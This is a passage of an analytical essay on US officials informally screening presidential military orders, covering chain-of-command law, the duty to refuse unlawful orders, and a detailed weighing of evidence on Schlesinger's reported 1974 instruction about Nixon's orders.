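# Senior Officials Informally Screening Presidential Military Orders in the United States, from 1974 to Automated Forces

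## How a presidential military order travels and where officials can check it

The president commands the armed forces, but a presidential order normally passes through several senior officials before any unit acts on it. Informal screening is an official's unwritten or unauthorized practice of checking, delaying or redirecting such orders before anyone carries them out. The oldest well-known case dates from 1974, when Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly grew so worried about President Richard Nixon's emotional state that he told the military to route any direct order from Nixon through him. James Baker, a former chief judge of the country's top military court, recounts the case in Just Security's *Obedience to Orders, Lawful Orders, and the Military’s Constitutional Compact* (2020). There are similar accounts of Secretary of Defense Mark Esper and General Mark Milley, then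 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, under President Donald Trump in 2020 and early 2021.

No statute provides for this kind of informal check, but Congress has set a route for military orders. Whether an official is doing his job when he delays an order depends largely on his place on that route.

### From the president to the unit

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to make rules for the forces. Congress used that power to write the chain of command, the line of people who can legally give military orders, into statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) traces the present arrangement to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which followed failed or costly operations in Iran in 1980 and Lebanon in 1983 and complaints that nobody knew who was in charge of them. Schlesinger worked under the earlier, more ambiguous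 chain.

If a president wants to bomb a militia camp in the Middle East, work on the order starts before the decision. According to two former government lawyers in Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, the president usually asks the military command for the region for a "concept of operations", a paper that sets out the mission, the forces and the objective. Senior lawyers from the National Security Council, the Pentagon, the chairman's office, the State and Justice Departments and the intelligence agencies then review it, while judge advocates (lawyers in uniform) do the same inside the command. Baker adds in his Just Security essay that these lawyers change or remove unlawful options before a commander or secretary chooses among them. If the system works, most bad proposals never become orders. But the review by lawyers from across the government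 is largely custom, and the two former government lawyers suspect that the administration skipped much of it before its 2025 strikes on suspected drug boats.

Once the president decides, the order goes to the secretary of defense, a civilian who has also used the title "Secretary of War" since September 2025. Section 113 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10-Armed Forces* (2022) gives the secretary "authority, direction, and control" over the whole department, subject to the president's direction. The secretary therefore has command authority, and is the only person between the president and the operational commanders who has it.

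Section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets the chain of command from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commander of a combatant command, "unless otherwise directed by the President." A president may therefore lawfully bypass the secretary, and can do so to avoid any screening the secretary has set up, provided he knows about it.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs comes next. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2023), the chairman outranks every other officer in the armed forces and is the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary, but "may not exercise military command" over any of those forces. Section 163 lets the president send communications to the combatant commanders through the chairman, and presidents do so. In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, a memorandum he gave to Congress in 2021,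 Milley cited a plan, signed by Trump, that sends such communications through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". He described himself as outside the chain of command but inside the chain of communication, the route by which orders and advice travel.

In practice, the chairman signs the document that starts a military operation, which is called an execute order. *U.S. Military Given Secret "Execute Order" on Cyber Operations* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) quotes the Pentagon's definition of it as an order that the chairman issues, at the secretary's direction, to carry out a president's decision. The order sets the day and hour and authorizes the commander's detailed plan. Only the president or the secretary can authorize the chairman to issue one. General Colin Powell signed the execute order for the 1991 Gulf War. The chairman has no power to command the war and cannot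 lawfully stop the order, but he sees it, handles it and can ask questions about it.

A combatant commander is a four-star officer who commands all US forces in a region or for a function. A second primer from the Congressional Research Service lists seven regional commands and four functional ones, including Strategic Command, which handles nuclear forces. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the next annual defense bill would add a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Section 164 of the U.S. Code lets a combatant commander employ the forces, organize them and set the chain of command beneath him. In the militia camp example, the head of Central Command directs his air component, the air component tasks a squadron, and a pilot drops the bomb. Each level can give binding orders to the next.

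Military law requires only that the recipient can understand an order as an order, whatever its form, which can cause confusion among senior officials. National Security Council staff tend to pass "guidance" to the Pentagon, and, as Baker explains in Just Security, that guidance is a military order if it comes from the president but only a suggestion if it comes from the staff. Officials began writing "cabinet memos" to record what a president had directed. Baker raises the same problem about Trump's tweets, and recommends that commanders insist on a written order and a documented legal review when an order is controversial or novel, partly because a written record helps show that the right person made the decision.

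### Which orders a service member must refuse

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for people in uniform, punishes disobedience only of lawful orders. *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), the Orders Project's handbook for lawyers, collects the relevant legal texts. Willfully disobeying a superior officer carries up to five years' confinement, and in wartime the penalty can be death. A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so anyone who disobeys one risks punishment. This inference does not apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime.

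Under a second rule, following orders is a defense to a criminal charge unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it. This is the test for a manifestly unlawful order. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which The Orders Project reprints, requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked. But the next passage says that subordinates need not "screen the orders of superiors for questionable points of legality" and may presume that an order is lawful unless they know otherwise.

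The duty to refuse an unlawful order is also weaker than "must refuse" suggests. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, points out that no text in military law defines an unlawful order and that the Code contains no crime of failing to disobey one. The duty comes from doctrine, professional custom, the prospect of standing trial without a defense, and the oath. Enlisted members swear to obey the president's orders, while officers swear only to support the Constitution and discharge the duties of their office. Many officers take the omission as an instruction to use judgment.

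Flagrantly unlawful orders are rare. Maurer, a former judge advocate, compares two orders from the campaign against drug boats. An order to kill the survivors of a sunken vessel would be unlawful on its face. The initial order to a drone operator to strike the vessel is harder to judge because it comes down the chain of command, concerns a military mission and violates no right of the operator. Most outside experts thought the strikes illegal, but the operator could not learn this from the court-martial manual's account of a superior officer's order. The Justice Department had also written a classified opinion on the strikes, and ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?* reports that this makes refusal exceedingly difficult.

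Service members who refuse an order because they wrongly believe it is illegal can be punished. In *United States v. New*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, a soldier had refused to wear United Nations insignia on his Army uniform because he thought the order was illegal. A court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. Whether the order was lawful was a question for the judge. In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Nohle writes that courts let soldiers weigh the rules that protect human dignity, such as the ban on killing prisoners, but give them no right to refuse because Congress never approved a war or because the war is one of aggression. A president can therefore exceed his legal powers and still issue orders that troops must follow. Nohle wants soldiers to have a right to refuse in those cases.

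The president faces little personal legal risk, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that presidents have absolute criminal immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers, which arguably include command of the armed forces. The two former government lawyers note in Just Security that it is still uncertain how far that protection extends to the people who carry out those acts.

### Troops at home and nuclear weapons

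The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the military to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The most important exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops into a state when he "considers" that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. It also lets him act against violence or conspiracy that obstructs federal law, or that deprives people of constitutional rights the state cannot or will not protect. He must first issue a proclamation telling the insurgents to disperse. In December 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Illinois*, narrowed a different statute that Trump had used to call up the National Guard, and Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) warns that the ruling may push presidents toward the Insurrection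 Act instead. The Act's limits remain in dispute. Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* summarizes a June 2026 meeting where lawyers described a tradition, going back to a 1960s Justice Department opinion, of reserving the Act for narrow cases, such as a state that asks for help or a court order that needs enforcing. They also thought that judges might hesitate to second-guess a president because the text is so broad. Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, find substantial limits in the drafting history, and Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that no court can decide how far to defer without examining that history. These arguments are of little help to an officer who receives an order under the Act, because it will seldom look manifestly unlawful at the time,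 even if a court later rules against it.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no one else needs to consent. This rule took shape in the early 1960s, when warning of an attack had shrunk to minutes. *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) recounts that planners feared rogue generals more than a rogue president. According to Milley's memorandum, the procedures require the process to begin with a decision conference, whose main participants are the secretary of defense, the chairman and legal counsel. They confirm that the order comes from the president, make sure the president is fully informed, and discuss whether the strike would be legal and proportionate, but the order does not require their agreement. Lindsay Cohn, a professor at the Naval War College, told Greenberg and Jacobson that nothing stops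 a president from giving the order straight to the head of Strategic Command, who would then have to judge its legality alone. The two accounts are probably compatible, because the documents Milley cites for the procedure are executive orders, presidential directives and Pentagon rules, which a president can change or override without asking Congress.

### The forms that screening takes

An official who distrusts an order, or the president who gave it, can respond in several ways. These responses differ considerably in law, but accounts of the same episode often don't distinguish between them.

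A senior official can require subordinates to call him before they act on anything from the White House. A secretary of defense who does this has a respectable argument, because the commanders already work under his authority and the normal chain runs through his office. A chairman of the Joint Chiefs has a weaker argument, because he may remind commanders of the usual procedure but cannot order them to wait for him. Cohn thought that a chairman may talk to commanders about whatever he likes, and that the propriety of the conversation depends entirely on what he says.

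Verifying an order is the narrower act of confirming that it is genuine, complete and from someone entitled to give it. A commander who does this before acting on an order is not disobeying anyone. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who studies civil-military relations, told Greenberg and Jacobson that a nuclear order that did not come through the chairman should raise red flags, and that the recipients should investigate before reacting.

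Advising against an order is clearly lawful, and giving such advice is the chairman's job. The U.S. Code requires him to present another Joint Chiefs member's dissenting advice with his own, and it allows any member to make recommendations to Congress after telling the secretary of defense. Advice becomes screening only when the adviser holds the order back until the president has listened.

Slow-walking, or delaying an order one dislikes without openly refusing it, is harder to identify. Large operations take time, and an extra week of planning looks much the same whether the official is being careful or obstructing the order. Military law does not permit deliberate delay. The court-martial manual, in the text that The Orders Project prints, requires immediate compliance with any order that does not allow for delay, and it counts "culpably inefficient" performance as dereliction of duty.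 But willful dereliction that injures nobody carries at most six months' confinement, compared with up to five years for open disobedience, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the officer intended. An official who wants to stop an order therefore has a strong incentive to delay it rather than refuse it. Delay also leaves the least evidence, which is one reason the historical record is so hard to interpret.

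Officers who dissent publicly risk prosecution. Using contemptuous words about the president is an offense even if the words are true, although criticism in a political discussion is not chargeable unless it is personally contemptuous. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, proposes a less public way to object to orders that are lawful but seem to damage the constitutional system. The officer would object in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general, and the commander could still go ahead. This "deliberative friction", as Shulkitas calls it, is nearly the opposite of informal screening, because the objection is recorded and does not block the order.

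Officials can openly check an order by refusing it. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that if an order was illegal he would tell the president so, and that he expected the president to ask what would be legal and the two of them to work out other options. Baker, who quotes these remarks in Just Security, reports having seen targets taken out of a president's hand because nobody had reviewed them for legality. Refusing as a group is far more dangerous than refusing alone, because under Article 94 of the Code, people who refuse orders in concert, with intent to override lawful military authority, commit mutiny, for which the maximum penalty is death. A group of generals who agree among themselves to ignore a lawful order would be close to committing mutiny. The Code does not apply to the civilian secretary, and the president's usual remedy against him is to fire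 him.

The last form is for the officer to leave. *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire* reports that in November 2025 the Joint Chiefs' chief lawyer advised that a commander who receives an unlawful order should ask to retire rather than resign in protest or provoke a dismissal. The head of Southern Command reportedly retired early after his objections to the boat strikes went unheeded, according to an article in Just Security. Leaving spares the officer from carrying out the order, but the order remains in force and passes to the next officer.

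### Verification and veto

In all of these forms, verifying an order differs from vetoing it. An official who verifies an order checks that it is real, complete and lawfully issued, and passes it on if it is. A veto stops a real and lawful order because the official disagrees with it. The law leaves ample room for verification but none for a veto by anyone below the president. Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* states that neither soldiers nor civil servants may disobey an order solely because they disagree with the policy.

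Suppose the president telephones a commander late at night and orders an attack. If the commander calls the secretary of defense, confirms that the order is genuine, has a lawyer review it, and then launches the attack, he has verified the order, even if this takes an hour. If he and the secretary instead agree on that call to hold the order until the president has slept, they have vetoed it, although an outside observer would see the same call in both cases.

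The line is unclear in at least two places. One is legal review, where a lawyer judging whether a strike is proportionate has to weigh expected harm against military gain, and a determined opponent of the strike can use that judgment to oppose it. Another is what Baker calls "lawful but awful" orders. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, describes the conflict these orders create for an officer, whose professional code requires obeying lawful orders and disobeying unethical ones.

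The other concern is the president's state of mind, which is the more serious of the two in the cases since 1974. Authentication establishes who gave an order, but an order from a president who is drunk, enraged or in despair will still pass every check of identity and form. An official who fears such an order has to rely on persuasion, hope that the order is also manifestly unlawful, or exercise a veto he has no right to. In Baker's account, Schlesinger wanted Nixon's orders to come to him so that he could determine whether the military should follow them, which could mean checking their authenticity or judging Nixon's state of mind.

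## Schlesinger's reported instruction in the last weeks of Nixon's presidency, 1974

By the spring of 1974, Richard Nixon was close to losing the presidency. Burglars working for his reelection committee had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters at the Watergate building in June 1972, Nixon had taken part in the cover-up, and Congress was moving toward impeachment. He resigned on August 9, 1974. During Nixon's last weeks in office, Schlesinger probably told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, face to face, to bring him any White House order that had bypassed his office and to let nobody act on it in the meantime. The popular version, in which Schlesinger feared a coup or a nuclear strike and ordered the military to ignore the president, goes further than the evidence supports.

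### Why Schlesinger was worried

The story usually starts with Joseph Laitin, the spokesman for the Office of Management and Budget, who worked next door to the White House. Taylor, in a popular article for the Warfare History Network, retells Laitin's account from Anthony Summers's book about Nixon. One day that spring, Laitin was about to climb a stairway near the White House situation room when Nixon, wild-eyed, ran down it and knocked him off balance, with six Secret Service agents in pursuit. Laitin returned to his office, called Schlesinger on a private line and asked whether Nixon could order a nuclear strike without Schlesinger's involvement. He added that in Schlesinger's place he would want to know which nearby combat troops would surround the White House if Nixon asked, and which other troops could overcome them and would answer only to the chain of command. Schlesinger hung up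 without replying.

The investigative reporter Seymour Hersh had published a less dramatic version in 1983, which TIME's *An Anonymous Trump Official Claims Insiders Are ‘Thwarting’ Him* quotes. In Hersh's version, Laitin raised the same two fears, about nuclear weapons and about troops around Washington, and asked whose orders the military would obey if the Supreme Court told Nixon to leave office and he refused. Laitin was an interested witness, since the White House (1974) announced that December that he would be nominated as the Pentagon's chief spokesman, a job on Schlesinger's staff. His story covers only what he asked, not what Schlesinger did about it.

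Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the Navy until the end of June 1974, told Schlesinger about a meeting Nixon had held with the Joint Chiefs the previous Christmas. Schlesinger remembered Zumwalt thinking that Nixon had been trying to find out whether the military would keep him in power in a crisis. This is weak evidence of Nixon's intentions, because it is Schlesinger's memory of Zumwalt's interpretation. Nixon is also supposed to have remarked that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. Senator Alan Cranston reportedly warned Schlesinger about the need to restrain "a berserk President". TIME, which repeats both the remark and the warning, also notes that Nixon believed it helped American foreign policy if enemies thought him slightly crazy.

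A more practical reason for concern was Nixon's habit of going around his secretaries of defense. Government Executive's *When Nixon Nailed the SecDef* (2014) describes a day in April 1972 when Nixon grew angry that a briefing he had ordered for 7 a.m. arrived at 8:30, the earliest that Secretary Melvin Laird could get to the White House. Later that day, Nixon complained to Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense* attributes tension and mistrust under Laird to this private channel. Nixon told the next secretary, Elliot Richardson, that he would go on seeing Moorer alone but promised to keep Richardson informed. Schlesinger, who followed Richardson in July 1973, at first met Nixon privately every four to six weeks, but the meetings became rarer as Watergate preoccupied Nixon. So by the summer of 1974,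 Schlesinger was seeing less of Nixon, who was known to deal directly with the chairman.

### The meeting with General Brown

By his own account, Schlesinger asked in July to see General George Brown, an Air Force officer who had just become chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Schlesinger told Brown that every order from the White House had to come to the secretary "directly, immediately upon receipt", and that there were to be no extraordinary measures. Taken literally, this required Brown only to inform Schlesinger, which he could have done by giving him a copy of an order while commanders carried it out.

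Brown's account is milder still. He said that a president could not normally get an order to the troops without the Pentagon knowing, because it would have to go through a high command center. Brown himself would have the order in two minutes and be in the secretary's office 30 seconds later. Taylor presents this as confirmation of Schlesinger's story, but in the words he quotes, Brown describes the normal process and mentions no instruction. Brown's remark that the secretary "had a responsibility to raise these sort of matters" is better evidence, because it implies that Schlesinger had raised them. Brown died in 1978, so he must have said both things within about four years of the events.

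Admiral James Holloway, who succeeded Zumwalt as head of the Navy, gave a much more dramatic account. He said Brown came to the other Chiefs straight from Schlesinger's office, with his hands shaking, and read to them from his notes. Schlesinger wanted all the Chiefs to agree that nobody would carry out any order unless all of them consented, and Brown spoke of fears of a coup involving the military. "We almost fell off our chairs," Holloway said. None of them wanted to speculate about what to do with a "screwy order from the President", and Holloway thought that five officers with an average of 40 years' experience would have found a way to make the right thing happen. He did not say that the Chiefs agreed to Schlesinger's request.

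Taylor gives no source for the quotations from Brown and Holloway, which is a weakness because so much depends on them. If the quotations are accurate, Holloway is the most valuable witness, because he heard about the meeting within minutes from one of its two participants and had no obvious reason to make Schlesinger look good.

Schlesinger later explained that the Air Force and the Marine Corps had worried him. The Air Force admired Nixon for getting its captured pilots home from Vietnam. General Robert Cushman, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had been Nixon's national security aide in the 1950s. As deputy director of the CIA, he had also been involved in giving agency resources to Howard Hunt, one of the men behind the Watergate burglary. The nearest troops to the White House were Marines, at a barracks in Washington and at the officer candidate school in Quantico, Virginia. Schlesinger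 thought Cushman might go along with a White House request for help, and that Army troops would then have to face down Marines in the capital, which he said "would've been a bloody mess."

### How the story came out, and how it grew

The public first heard of this on August 25, 1974, about two weeks after Nixon left office, when the *New York Times* ran a front-page story headlined "Pentagon Kept Tight Rein in Last Days of Nixon Rule". The story, which TIME quotes, reported that Schlesinger and Brown had watched the lines of command unusually closely. An unnamed senior Pentagon official said Schlesinger feared that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly and order them to block the "constitutional process", though the same official called the concern hypothetical. Schlesinger, quoted by name, said he had been careful not to interfere with the proper chain of command. Other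 newspapers carried similar reports. According to the OSD Historical Office's summary of them, Schlesinger had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him immediately of any White House order and to take no action without his approval.

President Gerald Ford then learned that the source of the reports was Schlesinger himself, who had discussed the matter at a lunch with journalists. The senior official may therefore have been Schlesinger, and the reports of August 1974 count as a single source, however many newspapers printed them. Ford was furious. In his 1979 memoir he called Schlesinger's conduct inexcusable and wrote that to suggest the armed forces might join in illegal action at such a moment was "to stab our armed forces in the back".

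Schlesinger never discussed the instruction with Ford and never apologized for it. In 1991 he told Pentagon historians that his instruction covered "any order" the White House sent to the military "other than through me". Such an order had to come straight to him and was "not to be acted upon". He said he wanted to protect the integrity of the chain of command. He said much the same in 2000 and added that protecting the chain was synonymous with protecting the Constitution.

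Other accounts go further. The historian Gil Troy (2017), in *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*, writes that Schlesinger ordered the Joint Chiefs to ignore any White House military initiative that lacked his signature. TIME (2018) describes an order that certain presidential commands, especially nuclear ones, be cleared with Schlesinger or Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser. By Trump's first term, the story was well enough known that General Milley reportedly thought of his own precautions as "pulling a Schlesinger", according to a book described in The Japan Times (2021).

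| Date of the account | Who gives it | What Schlesinger asked for | Which orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | Press reports, with Schlesinger as their source (OSD Historical Office) | Tell him at once and take no action without his say | Any from the White House |
| By 1978 | Brown (Taylor) | No request described; Brown would take an order to him within minutes | Troop orders |
| Undated | Holloway (Taylor) | A promise that nobody would act unless all the Chiefs agreed | Any |
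| Undated | Schlesinger (Taylor) | Bring every order to him on receipt | Any from the White House |
| 1991 | Schlesinger (OSD Historical Office) | Send the order to him and do not act on it | Those that had not come through him |
| 2017 | Troy | Ignore anything without his signature | White House military initiatives |
| 2018 | TIME | Clear the order with him or Kissinger | Certain orders, especially nuclear ones |

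Hersh's 1983 reconstruction is harder to place in this table because the passages TIME quotes don't give the wording of an instruction. They cover Laitin's questions and Schlesinger's motive, which was that he had "seen enough" not to "run risks with the future of the United States".

The accounts from people who were there differ mainly over whether an order had to wait. Brown's version includes no delay, but Schlesinger's does, both in the reports that came from him in August 1974 and in his interview 17 years later. The idea that commanders were to ignore the president comes from later writers, as does the detail about a signature. An order that a commander holds and passes to the secretary may still go out an hour later, unlike one he ignores.

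The 1991 wording also limits the instruction to orders that reached the military without going through Schlesinger's office, a detail most retellings leave out. The instruction did not cover orders that Nixon gave Schlesinger in the usual way, because Schlesinger would already know about them.

### Nuclear weapons and the "football"

The instruction probably wasn't specifically about nuclear weapons, although Laitin and Cranston feared a nuclear strike and "any order" would include an order to launch one. Brown spoke of troop orders, the *New York Times* wrote about military units blocking the constitutional process, and Schlesinger's explanation was about Marines. A nuclear rule would also have been much harder to apply, because the president has sole authority over nuclear weapons and the launch procedures leave only minutes to reach the secretary of defense.

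Kissinger's part in the story is the least believable. He and Schlesinger had been feuding for a year. In early June 1974, according to the OSD Historical Office, Schlesinger told his subordinates to accept no guidance "under the sun" from Kissinger's State Department and to report any they received. It would be strange if Schlesinger had then authorized Kissinger to clear nuclear orders for him a few weeks later. No participant's account of the July meeting mentions Kissinger.

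The nuclear "football" is the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president, with the documents and codes for ordering a strike. *‘Pulling a Schlesinger’* (Coontz, 2021) quotes the journalist Garrett Graff, who wrote in 2017 that someone had "quietly removed" the football from Nixon's hands and that it stayed at the White House with Ford when Nixon left for California on the morning of August 9. Graff connects this to Schlesinger's fear that a depressed and heavily drinking president might start a nuclear war.

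Nixon's helicopter left the White House at about ten in the morning, Kissinger received the letter of resignation at 11:35, and Ford took the oath just after noon. If Graff is right, Nixon was still the lawful president for an hour and a half or more but had no quick means of ordering a nuclear strike. Coontz goes further and writes that control over nuclear weapons rested briefly with Schlesinger and Kissinger. This cannot be legally correct, because Nixon kept the authority until his resignation took effect, and it then passed to Ford. A missing briefcase would have made the authority hard to use, but would not have given it to anyone else. Coontz also dates Nixon's farewell speech a month too late.

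The football could have stayed in Washington for an ordinary reason. Ford was to become president there at noon, while Nixon was flying over the middle of the country, and the case had to be with Ford at that moment. Officials were handling the transfer of nuclear responsibility that day. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on August 9 Ford sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency, under procedures that dated from the Eisenhower administration. Graff may well be right that the football stayed behind, but neither Graff's quoted words nor the record of Ford's memorandum shows who gave the instruction and why, so they don't establish that somebody withheld it from Nixon out of distrust.

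### The case that it never happened

History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* is the fullest attack on the story. The essay has no byline in the site's archive, but Stanley Kutler, a leading historian of Watergate, almost certainly wrote it. TIME credits him with its argument and its phrase about "corroborating documents", and Troy also names him as the sceptic who asked for a paper trail. The essay responds to Schlesinger's obituaries, so it dates from after March 2014, when *Schlesinger, Who’d Helmed CIA, Pentagon, Dies at Age 85* (Cronk, 2014) reported his death.

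Kutler's main point is that the information came from Schlesinger. He finds no document or public official that supports Schlesinger's version, and he says the documents and officials he did find contradict it.

The documents are three messages to military commanders. On August 8, the day before Nixon resigned, General Brown advised commanders in the United States and abroad to increase their vigilance but urged them not to be too eager about it. Two more messages went out over Schlesinger's name on August 9, one passing on Ford's thanks for the Defense Department's loyalty and the other promising Ford the department's full support. Kutler calls the August 9 messages boilerplate and sees no sign in them of a plan to stop a coup.

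Kutler also interviewed officers in the 1980s, and they were scornful of Schlesinger's message. Moorer, the former chairman, called it "ridiculous" because no officer could act outside the chain of command. An adjutant at Readiness Command in Florida said that Schlesinger was telling the military to do what it does "without prodding". General Bruce Palmer, who had headed that command, told Kutler, "Civilian supremacy was bred into me." Palmer found the message "not only unnecessary but insulting" and blamed the overactive imagination of Pentagon staff assistants.

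Kutler doubts that there was any danger. By the first week of August, he writes, Nixon had accepted that he must resign and was a broken man. Nobody has found evidence that Nixon or his staff prepared to resist with military force. General Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, later boasted to senators that there had been no tanks and no sandbags outside the White House. TIME's *A Loyalist's Departure* reports Haig saying, when he left the White House in 1974, that he had never worried about anyone there turning to the military to keep Nixon in power. Kutler gives Haig's assurances only limited weight, though, because Haig also said in 1979 that a lawful outcome had not been "a foregone conclusion".

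### How well the sceptical case holds up

Kutler is right about the 1974 press reports. Their only source was describing his own foresight. But the three messages have little bearing on whether Schlesinger gave Brown an instruction in July. They went to field commanders weeks later, as one president replaced another, and no account says that Schlesinger sent his instruction by cable. The officers who felt insulted were reacting to the August 9 messages, not to a July instruction. Moorer had retired by then, and there is no sign that Palmer or the adjutant would have known about a private conversation between the secretary and the chairman.

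Troy answers the demand for documents by saying that nobody would write down such an order. This is plausible, but the same reasoning would protect any story about a secret conversation from being checked. Schlesinger's military assistants also kept notebooks that recorded some of what he said, and the OSD Historical Office draws on them. In one entry from April 1974, Schlesinger tells his staff not to be "hot about moving out smartly" on the policy studies that Kissinger requested, which documents him slow-walking paperwork, though not a military order. For the July instruction, the same historians cite Ford's memoir, Schlesinger's 1991 interview and an earlier study by their own office. They would probably have cited the notebooks if an entry had described the instruction. The apparent lack of an entry counts only slightly against the story, because Schlesinger may have seen Brown alone,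 and an aide who did know might have thought it wiser not to write it down.

If Holloway's memory is right, Brown read written notes to the Chiefs. Those notes would be better evidence than all the later recollections together, but nobody is known to have come forward with them.

Kutler's claim that no official supported Schlesinger is too strong if Taylor's quotations are genuine. Brown corroborates that Schlesinger raised the subject and that an order from the White House would have gone to Schlesinger at once, but not that he gave an instruction to hold anything. Holloway does corroborate such an instruction, since he describes a request that nobody act without agreement, but in his account the agreement had to come from the Chiefs, not the secretary. The two officers contradict each other and Schlesinger on the details but agree that the conversation took place, which makes them more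 persuasive than if they had repeated his words. It would help to know where and when they originally made these statements.

The OSD Historical Office's *Defense Department and Other Government Officials Oral History Transcripts* lists four interviews with Schlesinger from 1990 and 1991, but not the November 7, 1991, interview that contains the words "not to be acted upon". Outside readers have to trust the official historians' quotation and cannot see what question he was answering.

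Kutler leaves out evidence that the danger may have been real. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, which Taylor quotes, that on August 2, 1974, Haig told him that Nixon was refusing to give way and that the 82nd Airborne Division might have to surround the White House to protect the president. Kissinger called this nonsense. Haig said he agreed completely and only wanted Kissinger to know what ideas people were discussing. Somebody near the president had therefore mentioned troops a week before he resigned, which is hard to reconcile with Haig's later statement that he had never worried about it. Still, this was far from a plan, and Haig was talking about protecting Nixon, not defying Congress. Schlesinger could have given the instruction even if his fears were groundless, but Kutler often treats evidence that Nixon was harmless as evidence that Schlesinger did nothing.

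Troy also argues that a proud public servant is more likely to risk his career for the country than to risk his reputation by inventing such a story. I give this more weight because Schlesinger told the story within weeks rather than decades later, while Brown and the other Chiefs were still in office and could have contradicted him. Telling it also hurt his standing with the new president. But he told it when Nixon could no longer fire him, and it made him look farsighted.

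The conversation with Brown probably took place, and Schlesinger probably asked to see any order that had bypassed him and to have it held until he had seen it. The first request is close to certain if Brown's words are authentic. The second rests on Schlesinger's account, with some support from Holloway. There is no good evidence that he told anyone to ignore the president or that he made a separate rule for nuclear weapons.

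### Whether Schlesinger exceeded his authority

Taylor describes the rules of the time as sending military orders from the president through the secretary of defense to the Joint Chiefs and then down to the forces. A White House aide who telephoned a Marine barracks would have been outside that chain. If Schlesinger told Brown to report such a call and make sure nobody acted on it, he was enforcing the chain of command, and it is hard to see what else a secretary should do.

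The secretary's authority over the forces is subject to the president's direction, so Schlesinger's standing instruction could not cancel a direct order from Nixon himself, though it could delay one. Whether such a delay would have been lawful depends on whether Schlesinger meant to hold the order only until he had verified it or until he agreed with it, which would have been a veto. His talk of protecting the chain of command suggests verification, but his remark that he would not "run risks with the future of the United States" suggests that he might have stopped a genuine order from a president he thought unfit.

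The request that Holloway remembered would have gone too far on any reading, because it would have let any one of five officers, none of whom commanded forces in that role, block a presidential order. The version requiring the secretary's signature has the same defect, because it makes the secretary a second commander in chief.

Schlesinger's instruction was therefore probably within his authority as he gave it, but using it to hold up an order might not have been. The secrecy troubles me more. No account has him telling Nixon what he had arranged. A president can overrule or dismiss a secretary for holding up irregular orders only if he knows about it.

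No improper order from Nixon is known to have reached the military, so the arrangement was apparently never tested. Another chapter of the official history, by the OSD Historical Office, credits Schlesinger with ensuring that Nixon gave no improper orders in his final days. That overstates his role, since there is no evidence that Nixon tried to give one. Taylor guesses that if Nixon had wanted troops in Washington, he could have had them by firing Schlesinger, and the Joint Chiefs would have acquiesced. The soldiers might then have balked if ordered to fire, four years after National Guardsmen had shot students at Kent State University. Nixon had already bypassed a cabinet officer who refused an order. In October 1973 he told Elliot Richardson, by then attorney general, to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, and when Richardson resigned instead, Nixon found another official who would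 do it.

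## Proposals to turn the informal check into law, 1974 to 2019

Schlesinger's instruction ended with Nixon's presidency, and no public rule replaced it. He had given it orally and in private. President Ford could have put something like it in writing, but he considered the instruction an insult to the armed forces. An older obstacle was that presidents had claimed sole authority over nuclear weapons largely to keep them away from generals. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces this to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when President Truman learned that a third bomb would be ready in about a week and told the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission. Letting a general or a defense secretary stop a launch would have given them some of the authority that presidents since Truman had mostly kept for themselves.

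Congress did little about it either. In 1972, two years before Schlesinger's instruction, Senator William Fulbright tried to bar the president from using nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war, as Whitlark (2019) notes in *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*. A House committee looked at launch authority in 1976, and the foreign affairs committees did not take up the subject again until 2017.

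### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, was training in California to be a missile launch officer. Launch officers work in pairs in an underground bunker, and both must turn their keys at the same moment to fire. The course thoroughly covered the safeguards on the crews, but when the class discussed pre-emptive strikes, Hering realized he had heard nothing about safeguards on the person who gives the order. After class, he asked the instructor how he could know that a launch order, in the words of Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane*, "came from a sane president". The instructor told him to put the question in writing.

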